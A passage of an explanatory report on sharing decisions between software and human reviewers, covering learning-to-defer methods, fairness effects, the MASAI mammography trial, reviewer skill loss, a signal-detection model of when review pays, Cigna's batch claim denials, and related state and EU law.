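| Suspected forgery | 30% | 35% | 37% | Software |

Only the blurred photographs go to the clerk. Suspected forgeries stay with the software, even though it is least sure about them, because the clerk sees only a copy of the document and is even worse at judging them.

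Suppose the lender gets 100 applications of each type and the clerk has time for 100. If the software decides everything, it makes 49 mistakes. If the clerk takes the blurred photographs, the total falls to 44. If she instead takes the suspected forgeries, which the software is least sure about, the total is 54, more than the software makes alone. So the machine's uncertainty alone is a poor guide to which cases a person should see.

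The rule picks the better of two deciders, but even the better one may not be good enough. When both are wrong about a third of the time, the lender should probably ask for the original document before either decides.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if consulting the expert carries no penalty, giving each case to whichever of the model or the expert is more likely to be right leads to the fewest mistakes. They note that such a penalty is easy to add. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets the penalty for deferring a case at β if the expert is right and α + β if the expert is wrong. A lender could therefore set a high α where mistakes are serious and a high β where clerks are scarce.

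### How software learns to defer

Nobody knows these probabilities for a new case, so the software has to estimate them from past ones. In the method that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, call "learning to defer", the software produces both a prediction and a probability of passing the case on. Training adjusts the two together to make this sum as small as possible over all past cases:

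(1 − s) × machine's loss + s × person's loss + s × γ.

Here s is 1 if the software refers the case to a person and 0 if it does not, a loss measures how wrong an answer was, and γ is a fixed penalty for each referral. Ordinary abstention leaves out the person's loss and keeps only a fixed penalty. That makes no difference if the person is equally good at every kind of case, but few people are. In one example from Madras and colleagues, software is poor at recognising melanomas that lack pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the software should judge them itself despite its uncertainty.

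Mozannar and Sontag treat "ask the expert" as one more answer the software can give. For each past case, training rewards the software for giving the right answer, and also for asking if the expert was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores for the blurred photographs, if 85% show genuine applicants and the clerk is right 90% of the time, would settle at

- accept: 0.85 / 1.90 = 0.45
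- reject: 0.15 / 1.90 = 0.08
- ask the clerk: 0.90 / 1.90 = 0.47.

The software chooses the option with the highest score, so it defers to the clerk. For the suspected forgeries, its own best answer would score 0.70 / 1.65 = 0.42 and deferring would score 0.65 / 1.65 = 0.39, so it would decide without the clerk.

Both methods need records of the information the software would have had, the person's decision, and the right answer. Experts' decisions are expensive to collect, so Mozannar and Sontag tested a way to use fewer of them. They had 50,000 small pictures of things such as cats and horses without human answers, and 5,000 with them. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict when people make mistakes, then used its predictions to fill in the missing information for the rest. The resulting system was right 96.3% of the time, against 95.1% for a simpler one that compared separate estimates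 of the software's and the person's confidence. However, it sent 48% of the pictures to a person, while the simpler system sent 21%. At those rates, the more accurate system is worth using only if avoiding one error justifies about 22 extra reviews.

The right answer may also be missing. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans, so it can't use those cases to judge its loan officer. A rule fitted to one officer's strengths may not suit the next officer. Researchers are still working on such complications. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) concerns experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) concerns experts who receive advice along with the case.

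### Making the combination fair

To make shared decisions fairer, Madras and colleagues add a penalty to the sum that training minimises:

α × ½ × (gap in false positive rates + gap in false negative rates).

The penalty is zero when the decisions satisfy equalized odds, and a larger α gives fairness more weight relative to accuracy. The gaps are computed from the final decisions, whoever made them, so the software can make up for a person's bias by passing her fewer cases from the group she treats badly.

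The software can adapt to a person's unreliability in the same way. In a test on the COMPAS data, the researchers simulated a decision-maker who was inconsistent about younger defendants by reversing 30% of the decisions about them. The software learned to pass on fewer of those cases, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the software or the simulated person alone. The test conditions were rather favorable, though, because the simulated person was another model that was given data on which defendants later committed violent crimes, which no judge could know.

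Combining software with a fair reviewer can produce less fair decisions than either would make alone. Mozannar and Sontag trained software to recognise hateful and offensive tweets. It wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. They paired it with a simulated reviewer who was equally reliable about both kinds of tweet and whose gap was only 3 points. When each tweet went to whichever of the two was more confident, the gap rose to 44.9 points. Their own method for deciding when to defer to the reviewer did not do significantly better. A platform that tested its software and reviewers separately would not have found this problem, so it needs to measure the gap in the final decisions.

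### Mistakes the software is sure about

Abstention catches only the mistakes that the software is unsure about. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) show in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that abstention can widen disparities when software is already less accurate for some groups. They tested abstention on five sets of images and text in which software was known to rely on misleading clues. For example, doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so software that looks for fluid in X-rays may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

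As the software abstained more, its average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five datasets. The results were much worse for the group with the lowest accuracy. In a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised that group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. In a dataset about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell, because the software's most confident answers about them were more likely to be wrong than its other answers about them.

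To see how the gap widens, suppose the software decides 1,000 cases from each of two groups, and then starts passing the 200 least certain cases in each group to a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Software's mistakes in all 1,000 cases | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, mistakes in the 200 least certain cases | 80 | 60 |
| Mistakes in the 800 cases it keeps | 20 | 140 |
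| Reviewer's mistakes in the other 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistakes in the final decisions | 40 | 160 |

Both groups benefit, and the reviewer treats them exactly alike. But group B started with twice as many mistakes as group A and now has four times as many, because most of its mistakes were in cases the reviewer never saw.

Jones and colleagues found that abstention helped every group when they first trained the software to be about equally accurate for all of them. An organisation should therefore reduce the disparities in its software before it relies on abstention. This kind of training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

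Another approach is for the software to abstain when its answer looks discriminatory, even if it is confident. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, built a system called IFAC that does this. In one of their tests, the software predicts whether someone has a high income, and IFAC checks each prediction as follows:

1. It looks for a suspicious pattern that covers the person. For instance, the software may predict low incomes for Black women in their thirties who work in management much more often than for other managers of that age.
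2. If it finds one, it compares the ten most similar white men in the training data with the ten most similar people from other groups. If the share with high incomes differs by more than 30 percentage points, it treats the prediction as unfair.
3. It keeps a prediction that is fair and confident, and passes on one that is fair but uncertain.
4. It passes on a prediction that is unfair but confident. If a prediction is both unfair and uncertain, IFAC reverses it without asking anyone.

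Lenders and colleagues had the software abstain on about a fifth of the cases. When it abstained only because of uncertainty, the rate at which it wrongly predicted a low income differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, with white men and Black women furthest apart. With IFAC, the largest gap was 20 points. IFAC also lowered accuracy somewhat. One version of the software was right about 80% of the cases it decided with IFAC, compared with 83% when it abstained only because of uncertainty. On a second dataset, about reoffending in Wisconsin, IFAC improved fairness less but barely reduced accuracy.

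The reviewer also gets the reasons for each suspicion. In one example, many of the white men in the comparison had more education than the woman and worked longer hours, so a reviewer might let the prediction of a low income stand. In another, the men matched the woman in these respects, so the reviewer would have good reason to override the prediction. Such explanations are more useful than a referral alone, though Lenders and colleagues did not test whether they help real reviewers make better decisions. The method also requires people to settle a fairness criterion first, including which groups to compare and how large a difference to accept. Automatic reversal is also odd in a system meant to involve people, especially when the software is unsure.

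### Do people and machines do better together?

Most tests of deferral have used simulated people. The broadest evidence about real people comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It covers 370 comparisons between people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences in performance in standard deviations, using Hedges' g, so that results from different tasks can be compared.

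People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64). But the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better by itself:

| | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| Tasks that involved choosing between options | −0.27 |
| Tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 |
| People were better than AI alone | +0.46 |
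| AI was better than people alone | −0.54 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the comparisons involved such tasks, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. The last two rows are the most useful for sharing decisions. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another experiment by the same researchers, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

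However, these results mostly concern decision support, since in more than 95% of the human-AI systems studied, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments the true effect could be anything from a substantial loss to a large gain. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason not to assume that adding a person to a better machine will help, but it provides very little evidence about whether a good deferral rule would.

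The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that only ten included experiments in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. A typical participant made about 30 decisions in one session without ever finding out which were correct. Combinations did somewhat better in the experiments with feedback. The difference was clearest when the AI also explained its advice, with g at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, although the positive figure could still be due to chance. Berger and colleagues note that none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so something else about them may explain the difference, and call for experiments that do vary it.

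*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested routing more directly. Online workers and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several workers was right 80.6% of the time. Using the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the workers' vote for the other 280 sentences raised accuracy to 89.3%. On those 280 sentences, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so sending them to people helped even though the AI was better overall.

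Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers also saw the web pages and quotations the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict and reasoning made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so it did not help overall. A system that hands a case to a person because its confidence is low should therefore probably not show that person its tentative answer.

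These gains are modest for the work involved, since each sentence had five or six human ratings on average. A rule based only on confidence was enough here because the workers' accuracy fell less than the AI's on the difficult sentences. The same rule would have done harm on the lender's suspected forgeries, where the clerk is worse than the software.

### Sharing the reading of mammograms

Experiments like these measure accuracy on a task, but they don't track what happens to people afterwards. In medicine, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most used similar short-term measures instead of patient outcomes, and that relatively few concerned screening. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is an exception because it followed women for two years after their mammograms.

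In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the suspicious areas the AI had marked. The AI's score determined how many radiologists read a mammogram, but a radiologist always decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

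Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the effects of AI support on workload and detection in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear mammogram and the next screening, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

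| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the trial, radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with hardly any increase in false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are therefore an important check. They should have become more common if the AI had only helped find harmless cancers while the single readers missed dangerous ones. They were 12% less common, although the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that the new procedure was not much worse on this measure,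 which is what it was designed to test, but not that it was better.

This trial is the best evidence that sharing work according to a machine's score can succeed in practice. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, because the radiologists also had the AI's score and marks. The trial tested only one AI system in one country. It also didn't collect data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether the AI more often gave women in some groups falsely low scores, and so assigned them only one reader.

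### Reviewers who see only hard cases

MASAI's radiologists kept reading every kind of mammogram. Under a deferral rule, however, people see only the cases the machine passes to them, which changes their work.

People will make mistakes more often when the machine passes them only the cases it is unsure about. Jain and colleagues' workers judged 81% of all the sentences correctly, but only 71% of those on which the AI was unsure. A lender that measures its clerk's error rate on ordinary applications and uses it in the deferral rule will therefore send her too many difficult ones. Her error rate will also rise because she no longer gets the easy cases, and a manager who compares her record before and after the change may wrongly conclude that she has become careless.

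Her sense of how common fraud is may also change. If 2% of all applicants are impostors but 30% of those the software refers to her are, she will come to expect an impostor in almost every third file. That is appropriate for the referrals, but she may be far too suspicious if the software breaks down and she has to handle everyone. If the camera works badly on dark skin, many of the genuine applicants she sees will be Black people whom the software referred only because of a poor photograph. She should know why it referred each applicant, so that she does not treat the referral itself as evidence of fraud.

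Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding things an overseer can do: take over when the system reaches its limits, detect its errors, and work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Even the first requires the overseer to know enough about the situation to take over safely, and a clerk who sees only one blurred photograph from an application may not.

### Losing the skill

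People who decide fewer cases may also get worse at deciding them. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before and 22.4% after. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so this does not prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills, but a fall of that size within a few months is worrying.

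Practice can make an AI's help less useful. The individual workers in Jain and colleagues' study were right 75.1% of the time at first and 82.7% in a later round. In the later round, the AI's evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and seeing its verdict, reasoning and confidence made them less accurate. A rule for dividing cases between people and software, or for helping the people who get them, can therefore go out of date even if the software stays the same.

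Skill loss can also reinforce itself. Suppose the lender's clerk gets out of practice and her error rate on blurred photographs rises from 10% to 14%. Adding the review cost brings this to 16%, which is more than the software's 15%. When the lender next updates the rule, it will send the blurred photographs to the software too, leaving the clerk no cases to practise on. Each update would be correct by the formula, but nobody would be able to take over from the software or notice if it got worse.

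To prevent this, the lender could send the clerk a random one in twenty of the applications the software would otherwise decide, mixed in with the referrals and without the software's answer. This would keep her in practice on ordinary applications, though by the formula it wastes her time, because the software is better at these cases. Once the lender had verified the applicants' identities, it would also know how often the software is wrong when its confidence is high, and whether the clerk's own error rate has changed.

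## How much review is worth doing, and when?

Under a deferral rule, the clerk, rather than the software, decides some applications. Organisations more often use the software for every case and pay someone to check its decisions. The reviewer may correct a mistake or replace a right decision with a wrong one, and her time costs money either way.

### Review as signal detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying human oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is an inaccurate or unfair output. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her response bias, or how readily she reports an error when she suspects one. Of two reviewers with the same sensitivity, one may override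 at the slightest doubt, catching most errors but spoiling many correct outputs, while the other hardly overrides anything.

To work out whether a review is worth doing, let

- e be the machine's error rate,
- h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects,
- f the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides,
- L₁ the loss from an uncorrected error,
- L₂ the loss from a false override, and
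- c the cost of one review.

The net benefit of reviewing a case is then, on average,

ehL₁ − (1 − e)fL₂ − c.

As an illustration, suppose the software decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. When a reviewer checks cases, she corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct decisions. She could review all 10,000 cases, or only the 1,000 that the software flags as doubtful, which contain 300 of the 500 errors.

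| | No review | Review of all 10,000 | Review of 1,000 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 500 | 200 | 320 |
| False overrides | 0 | 475 | 35 |
| Total mistakes | 500 | 675 | 355 |

Reviewing every output makes the decisions worse, even though the reviewer catches most of the errors and accepts 95% of the correct outputs. Correct outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, so wrongly overriding 5% of the correct ones introduces more errors than the reviewer fixes. The same reviewer improves the decisions considerably when reviewing only the flagged cases, because 30% of those are wrong.

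Review pays when

e > (fL₂ + c) / (hL₁ + fL₂).

If an uncorrected error and a false override are equally bad and review costs nothing, the reviewer in the example helps only when more than about 7.7% of the outputs she sees are wrong. If an uncorrected error is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.8%, and she should review everything. So a hospital and a library could use the same software and equally good reviewers, and rightly review very different shares of its output.

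The amount of review also depends on how well the software identifies the cases it is likely to get wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each system, they looked for the rule that sent the fewest audits to a clinician while reaching a chosen reliability, then checked the rule on new cases. Without review, the language models GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would miss this difference of about a quarter in the reviewers' workload.

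The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, so it should be applied to each group separately as well as to the total. Suppose the 10,000 applicants are split evenly between two groups, and the software is equally accurate for both. The reviewer wrongly overrides 2% of correct outputs in one group and 8% in the other. After she has reviewed everything, the review has created a disparity between the groups, with 195 mistakes in the first and 480 in the second.

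### When nobody agrees what an error is

Langer and colleagues point out that a reviewer needs a standard of fairness before she can look for unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a vendor's hiring software that comes with minimum selection rates for minority groups, and asks whether the employer's overseer would be bound by the vendor's definition of fairness. If she is not, her employer and the vendor may judge the same override differently.

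Suppose a reviewer reinstates 100 applicants whom the software marked down for a career break. She has made 100 corrections if career breaks should not count, but 100 false overrides if they should, although her sensitivity and the files are the same in both cases. An organisation whose fairness criterion is disputed therefore has to settle the dispute, at least provisionally, before it can use the formula.

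### Rare errors

Signal detection theory shows how the reviewer's h and f should change as errors become rarer. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the simplest version of the theory to people who work with automated classifiers. In this version, each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. These impressions follow one bell curve for correct outputs and another, of the same width, for errors. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is her sensitivity, d′. She overrides an output whenever the impression exceeds her threshold.

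A reviewer with h = 60% and f = 5% has a d′ of about 1.9. To make the total loss as small as possible, she should override only if her impression is more likely to come from an error than from a correct output by a factor of at least

(1 − e)L₂ / (eL₁).

With equal losses and an error rate of 5%, that factor is 19. Her actual threshold corresponds to a factor of less than 4, which would suit a pile in which about a fifth of the outputs were wrong. She does harm in the full pile because she overrides too readily for errors that rare. Here is what she could achieve with the same sensitivity and the best threshold for each pile:

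| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors she corrects | Correct outputs she overrides | Mistakes per 10,000, before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 8% | 3,000 → 1,490 |
| 5% | 27% | 0.6% | 500 → 422 |
| 1% | 7% | 0.04% | 100 → 97 |

When one output in a hundred is wrong, this reviewer does best by letting 93% of the errors through, so her review achieves almost nothing. A manager who saw only her catch rate might accuse her of negligence. Her threshold for overriding should be lower if uncorrected errors are much worse than false overrides. If 5% of outputs are wrong and an uncorrected error is ten times as bad as a false override, she should correct 73% of the errors and accept wrongly overriding 10% of the correct outputs.

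This calculation assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and stays equally alert. Real reviewers usually have to guess the rate from past cases, and after a month without a mistake they may stop looking for one. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring because they struggle to stay vigilant. So as a machine improves, a reviewer may lose sensitivity as well as raise her threshold.

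### Workload and time

Reviewers can have too much work or too little. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, calls these problems "verification burdens" and "vigilance atrophy", and observes that they can affect the same person on the same day and call for almost opposite remedies. For example, giving a reviewer more files may keep her alert when she is bored, but it will not help when she already has too many.

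Haste should mainly reduce sensitivity, because a reviewer who skims a file sees fewer clues. If her sensitivity (d′) falls from 1.9 to 1 and she still wrongly overrides 5% of correct outputs, she will correct only 26% of errors. Her review of the 1,000 flagged cases then lowers the total number of mistakes from 500 to 457, compared with 355 at the higher sensitivity. At the lower sensitivity, she reduces mistakes only in groups of cases where more than 16% of outputs are wrong.

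The experiments described earlier suggest that such losses are realistic, though they did not vary workload. Green and Chen's hurried online participants did worse than the tool that advised them. Google DeepMind's study found that people also make more mistakes on cases the machine is unsure about, so using the same h and f for flagged and ordinary cases may be too optimistic. If the reviewer corrects only 45% of the errors in the flagged pile and overrides 10% of the correct outputs, the total is 435, which is still better than no review.

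The design of the review screen matters too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps a person weigh hypotheses. The study used signal detection because two designs can produce the same accuracy but lead people to demand different amounts of evidence, and so make different kinds of mistakes. Expertise in the subject did not protect participants from this effect. A bank that changes its review screen should therefore measure false overrides and missed errors again, even if overall accuracy has not changed.

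An organisation can measure h by adding past cases with known errors to the queue and removing them before they take effect. With 50 such cases, an observed rate of 60% would be accurate to within about 14 percentage points. It can estimate f by having a second team verify a sample of overrides and of the outputs the reviewer accepted. The planted cases also make errors more frequent, which may help the reviewer stay alert but may also lead her to override more real outputs than she should.

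Managers often measure speed instead, because it is easier. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a machine's outputs quickly. An American health insurer is an extreme example.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software to pick out claims that did not match its list of accepted tests and treatments for each illness, known as PXDX (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"). Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

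That comes to about 100 hours. At five minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many cases they had handled. One doctor had denied 121,000 claims in the two months.

The economics explain the system quite well. Former executives said that processing a denial properly could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had been less expensive to pay cheap claims. In the formula's terms, c was larger than anything a review could save, so review was not worth doing. Cigna then began denying claims without review instead of paying them. In 2014, when it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. It added the test even though it also expected a "negative customer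 experience".

A wrongful denial cost the patient a few hundred dollars and cost Cigna nothing unless the patient appealed, which Cigna estimated 5% would do. Whoever decides how much review to do should count losses to everyone affected, but an insurer that counts only its own has little reason to pay for careful reviewers.

One patient who did appeal, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, had received a $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

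Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment of routine claims. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The documents show how little time the doctors spent, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. People wrote the PXDX list, so the case is more about review in name only than about machine learning.

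### Litigation and new rules

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued in March by the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors did decide. The judge held that the promise did not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the patients alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.

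At that stage the judge had to accept the patients' account as true, so his ruling does not establish what Cigna did. He also found that three of the six patients could not sue over PXDX, because the evidence showed that Cigna had not used it on their claims. In its reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". On October 30, 2026, the patients asked the court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

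Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws in 2025 restricting how insurers use AI, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026), although a presidential order of December 2025 is meant to override most state rules on AI. State rules differ in ways that affect the quality of review. An Oklahoma bill described in Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* would require a qualified person to review each determination, but not to use independent judgement, so Cigna's doctors might have complied with such a rule just by clicking. Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires people who deny authorization on medical grounds to exercise independent medical judgement and forbids them to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, according to the National Law Review's *Additional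 States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

Utah's rule is better targeted, since a mandatory review adds to c whether or not it corrects any errors. But a doctor who agrees with the software after one second can still claim to have used her own judgement. A regulator would need to see how long reviews take and how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

The definition of AI also matters. Cigna's chief executive told Congress in January 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial", which may be true of a company that uses a list instead. Indiana's March 2026 law avoids this problem by covering any automated process. It requires a person to look at the patient's medical record before an insurer relies solely on such a process to downcode a claim (pay for a cheaper service than the one billed).

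### Before use, before effect or afterwards

The formula applies to reviewing individual decisions, usually before they take effect. An organisation can also spend its reviewers' time on a trial before launch or on checking past decisions.

| | Before use | Before a decision takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly fixed, however many decisions follow | Rises with every case reviewed | Low for a sample, but remedies can be expensive |
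| Delay | Postpones the launch | Postpones each decision reviewed | Postpones no decision, but errors continue until someone finds them |
| Reversibility of harm | Prevents harm, so nothing needs reversing | Prevents harm in the cases reviewed | Reverses only what a new decision or compensation can undo |
| Unfairness it can detect | Gaps between groups in test data, and biased labels or aims | Mistakes in one person's file, and circumstances the machine did not know about | Gaps between groups in real use, changes over time, and mistakes that people appeal |

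The cost of reviewing every decision before it takes effect grows with the number of decisions, while the cost of a trial stays fixed. If a review costs 5 euros, a trial with 3,000 cases costs 15,000 euros whether the software later makes 10,000 decisions or 10 million. Reviewing every decision would cost 50,000 euros for the smaller number and 50 million for the larger. A trial is therefore much cheaper than full review for a large system, but it cannot reveal a fault that appears only when applicants or their phones change. Checks on past decisions can reveal such a fault, although they may take months to detect a gap between groups.

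Reviewing decisions before they take effect also makes people wait, including those the machine has treated correctly. If 120 files arrive each day and the reviewers can handle 100, then after 50 working days there is a backlog of 1,000 files and a new applicant waits ten working days. Managers will then press reviewers to work faster, which lowers their sensitivity.

Sending favourable decisions out at once and holding only refusals for review would reduce the wait. Many of the state laws on insurance similarly require a person for denials but not for approvals. If a tenth of decisions are refusals, this removes nine-tenths of the review work. It suits insurance, where a wrongful approval costs some money but a wrongful denial may leave a patient without treatment. It would suit identity checks less well, because accepting someone with a stolen passport harms its owner.

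The choice among the three also depends on what might go wrong. Reading refusals one at a time would have been a good way to help van Terheyden, whose doctor had a reason for the test that the list did not contain, but it would be a poor way to discover whether the list denied more claims from women than from men. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent for denial did not include the patient's race or gender, so the doctors who signed them could not have noticed such a difference.

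### A right to be heard

So far, we have assumed that review is worth doing only if it improves decisions. The EDPS shares this view, defining effective oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Sterz and colleagues also start from the idea that oversight should not be an end in itself. But one can object that people are owed a human decision-maker, or at least a hearing, even if the machine is more accurate.

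*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal scholars have defended human intervention as a protection of human dignity. Part of the idea is that no profile fully determines who someone is. If software refuses a loan applicant because people like her tend to default, she has had no chance to show that she is different. A loan officer who listens to her and still refuses has at least treated her as someone who can give reasons. If being treated this way matters in itself, the formula leaves out a benefit.

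Most earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues review found that people consider human decision-makers fairer than machines. Few made the comparison that matters for oversight, between a machine alone and a machine working with a person, and their results were mixed. Two found no significant difference in perceived fairness when a person supervised every decision or only the uncertain ones. A third found that adding a person could make a procedure seem fairer for simple tasks, but for complex ones only when participants could compare the options directly.

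Yurrita and colleagues then interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes to holidaymakers, and surveyed 223 people about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals. In the survey, either software decided alone or a person and software decided together. Participants saw the person and software together as more able and more benevolent than software alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity more highly also thought the process fairer. The source of the software's data made no clear difference to how participants saw the decision-maker, nor did whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities.

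These participants judged a scenario described to them and had not lost income or spoken to an official. They responded to being told that a person was involved, regardless of what that person would have done. This is a little worrying, because an organisation could gain the same goodwill with a reviewer who does nothing. Van Terheyden's denial letter carried the signature of a doctor who had almost certainly not opened his file.

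A dignity argument cannot justify that kind of review. A hearing respects an applicant only if the person conducting it hears what she has to say and can change the result. Such a hearing would often improve accuracy too, since the applicant may have information that the software lacks. When it doesn't, the benefit to her dignity has to be weighed against the extra mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewing all 10,000 cases produced 175 more mistakes than reviewing none, and the people harmed by those mistakes have dignity too. Some decisions, such as sending someone to prison, may be grave enough that a person should make them anyway. For an ordinary loan, that many extra mistakes seems hard to justify when most applicants never speak to anyone during the review.

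A bank could instead offer a hearing to everyone it refuses. If it refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants and 200 accept the offer, the hearings cost 8,000 euros at 40 euros each, compared with 50,000 for a quick look at every file. The bank could also let the officer change only refusals, so that no approved applicant would lose a loan through her mistake. But if as few people asked for a hearing as Cigna expected to appeal, only 50 would get one, so the bank would have to make the offer clear and easy to accept.

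## What does the law ask of human reviewers, and does it protect people?

In the European Union, an applicant whom a bank refuses may already have a right to something like the hearing described above, depending on who made the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a loan officer really makes the decision and uses the software only for advice, Article 22 normally does not apply, even though she may pass on the software's bias, as people did in the hiring experiments.

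Software may still decide alone, but only when a contract with the person makes it necessary, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. Where the decision rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A human reviewer may therefore become involved only after the software has refused her, and only if she asks.

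### When a credit score is the decision

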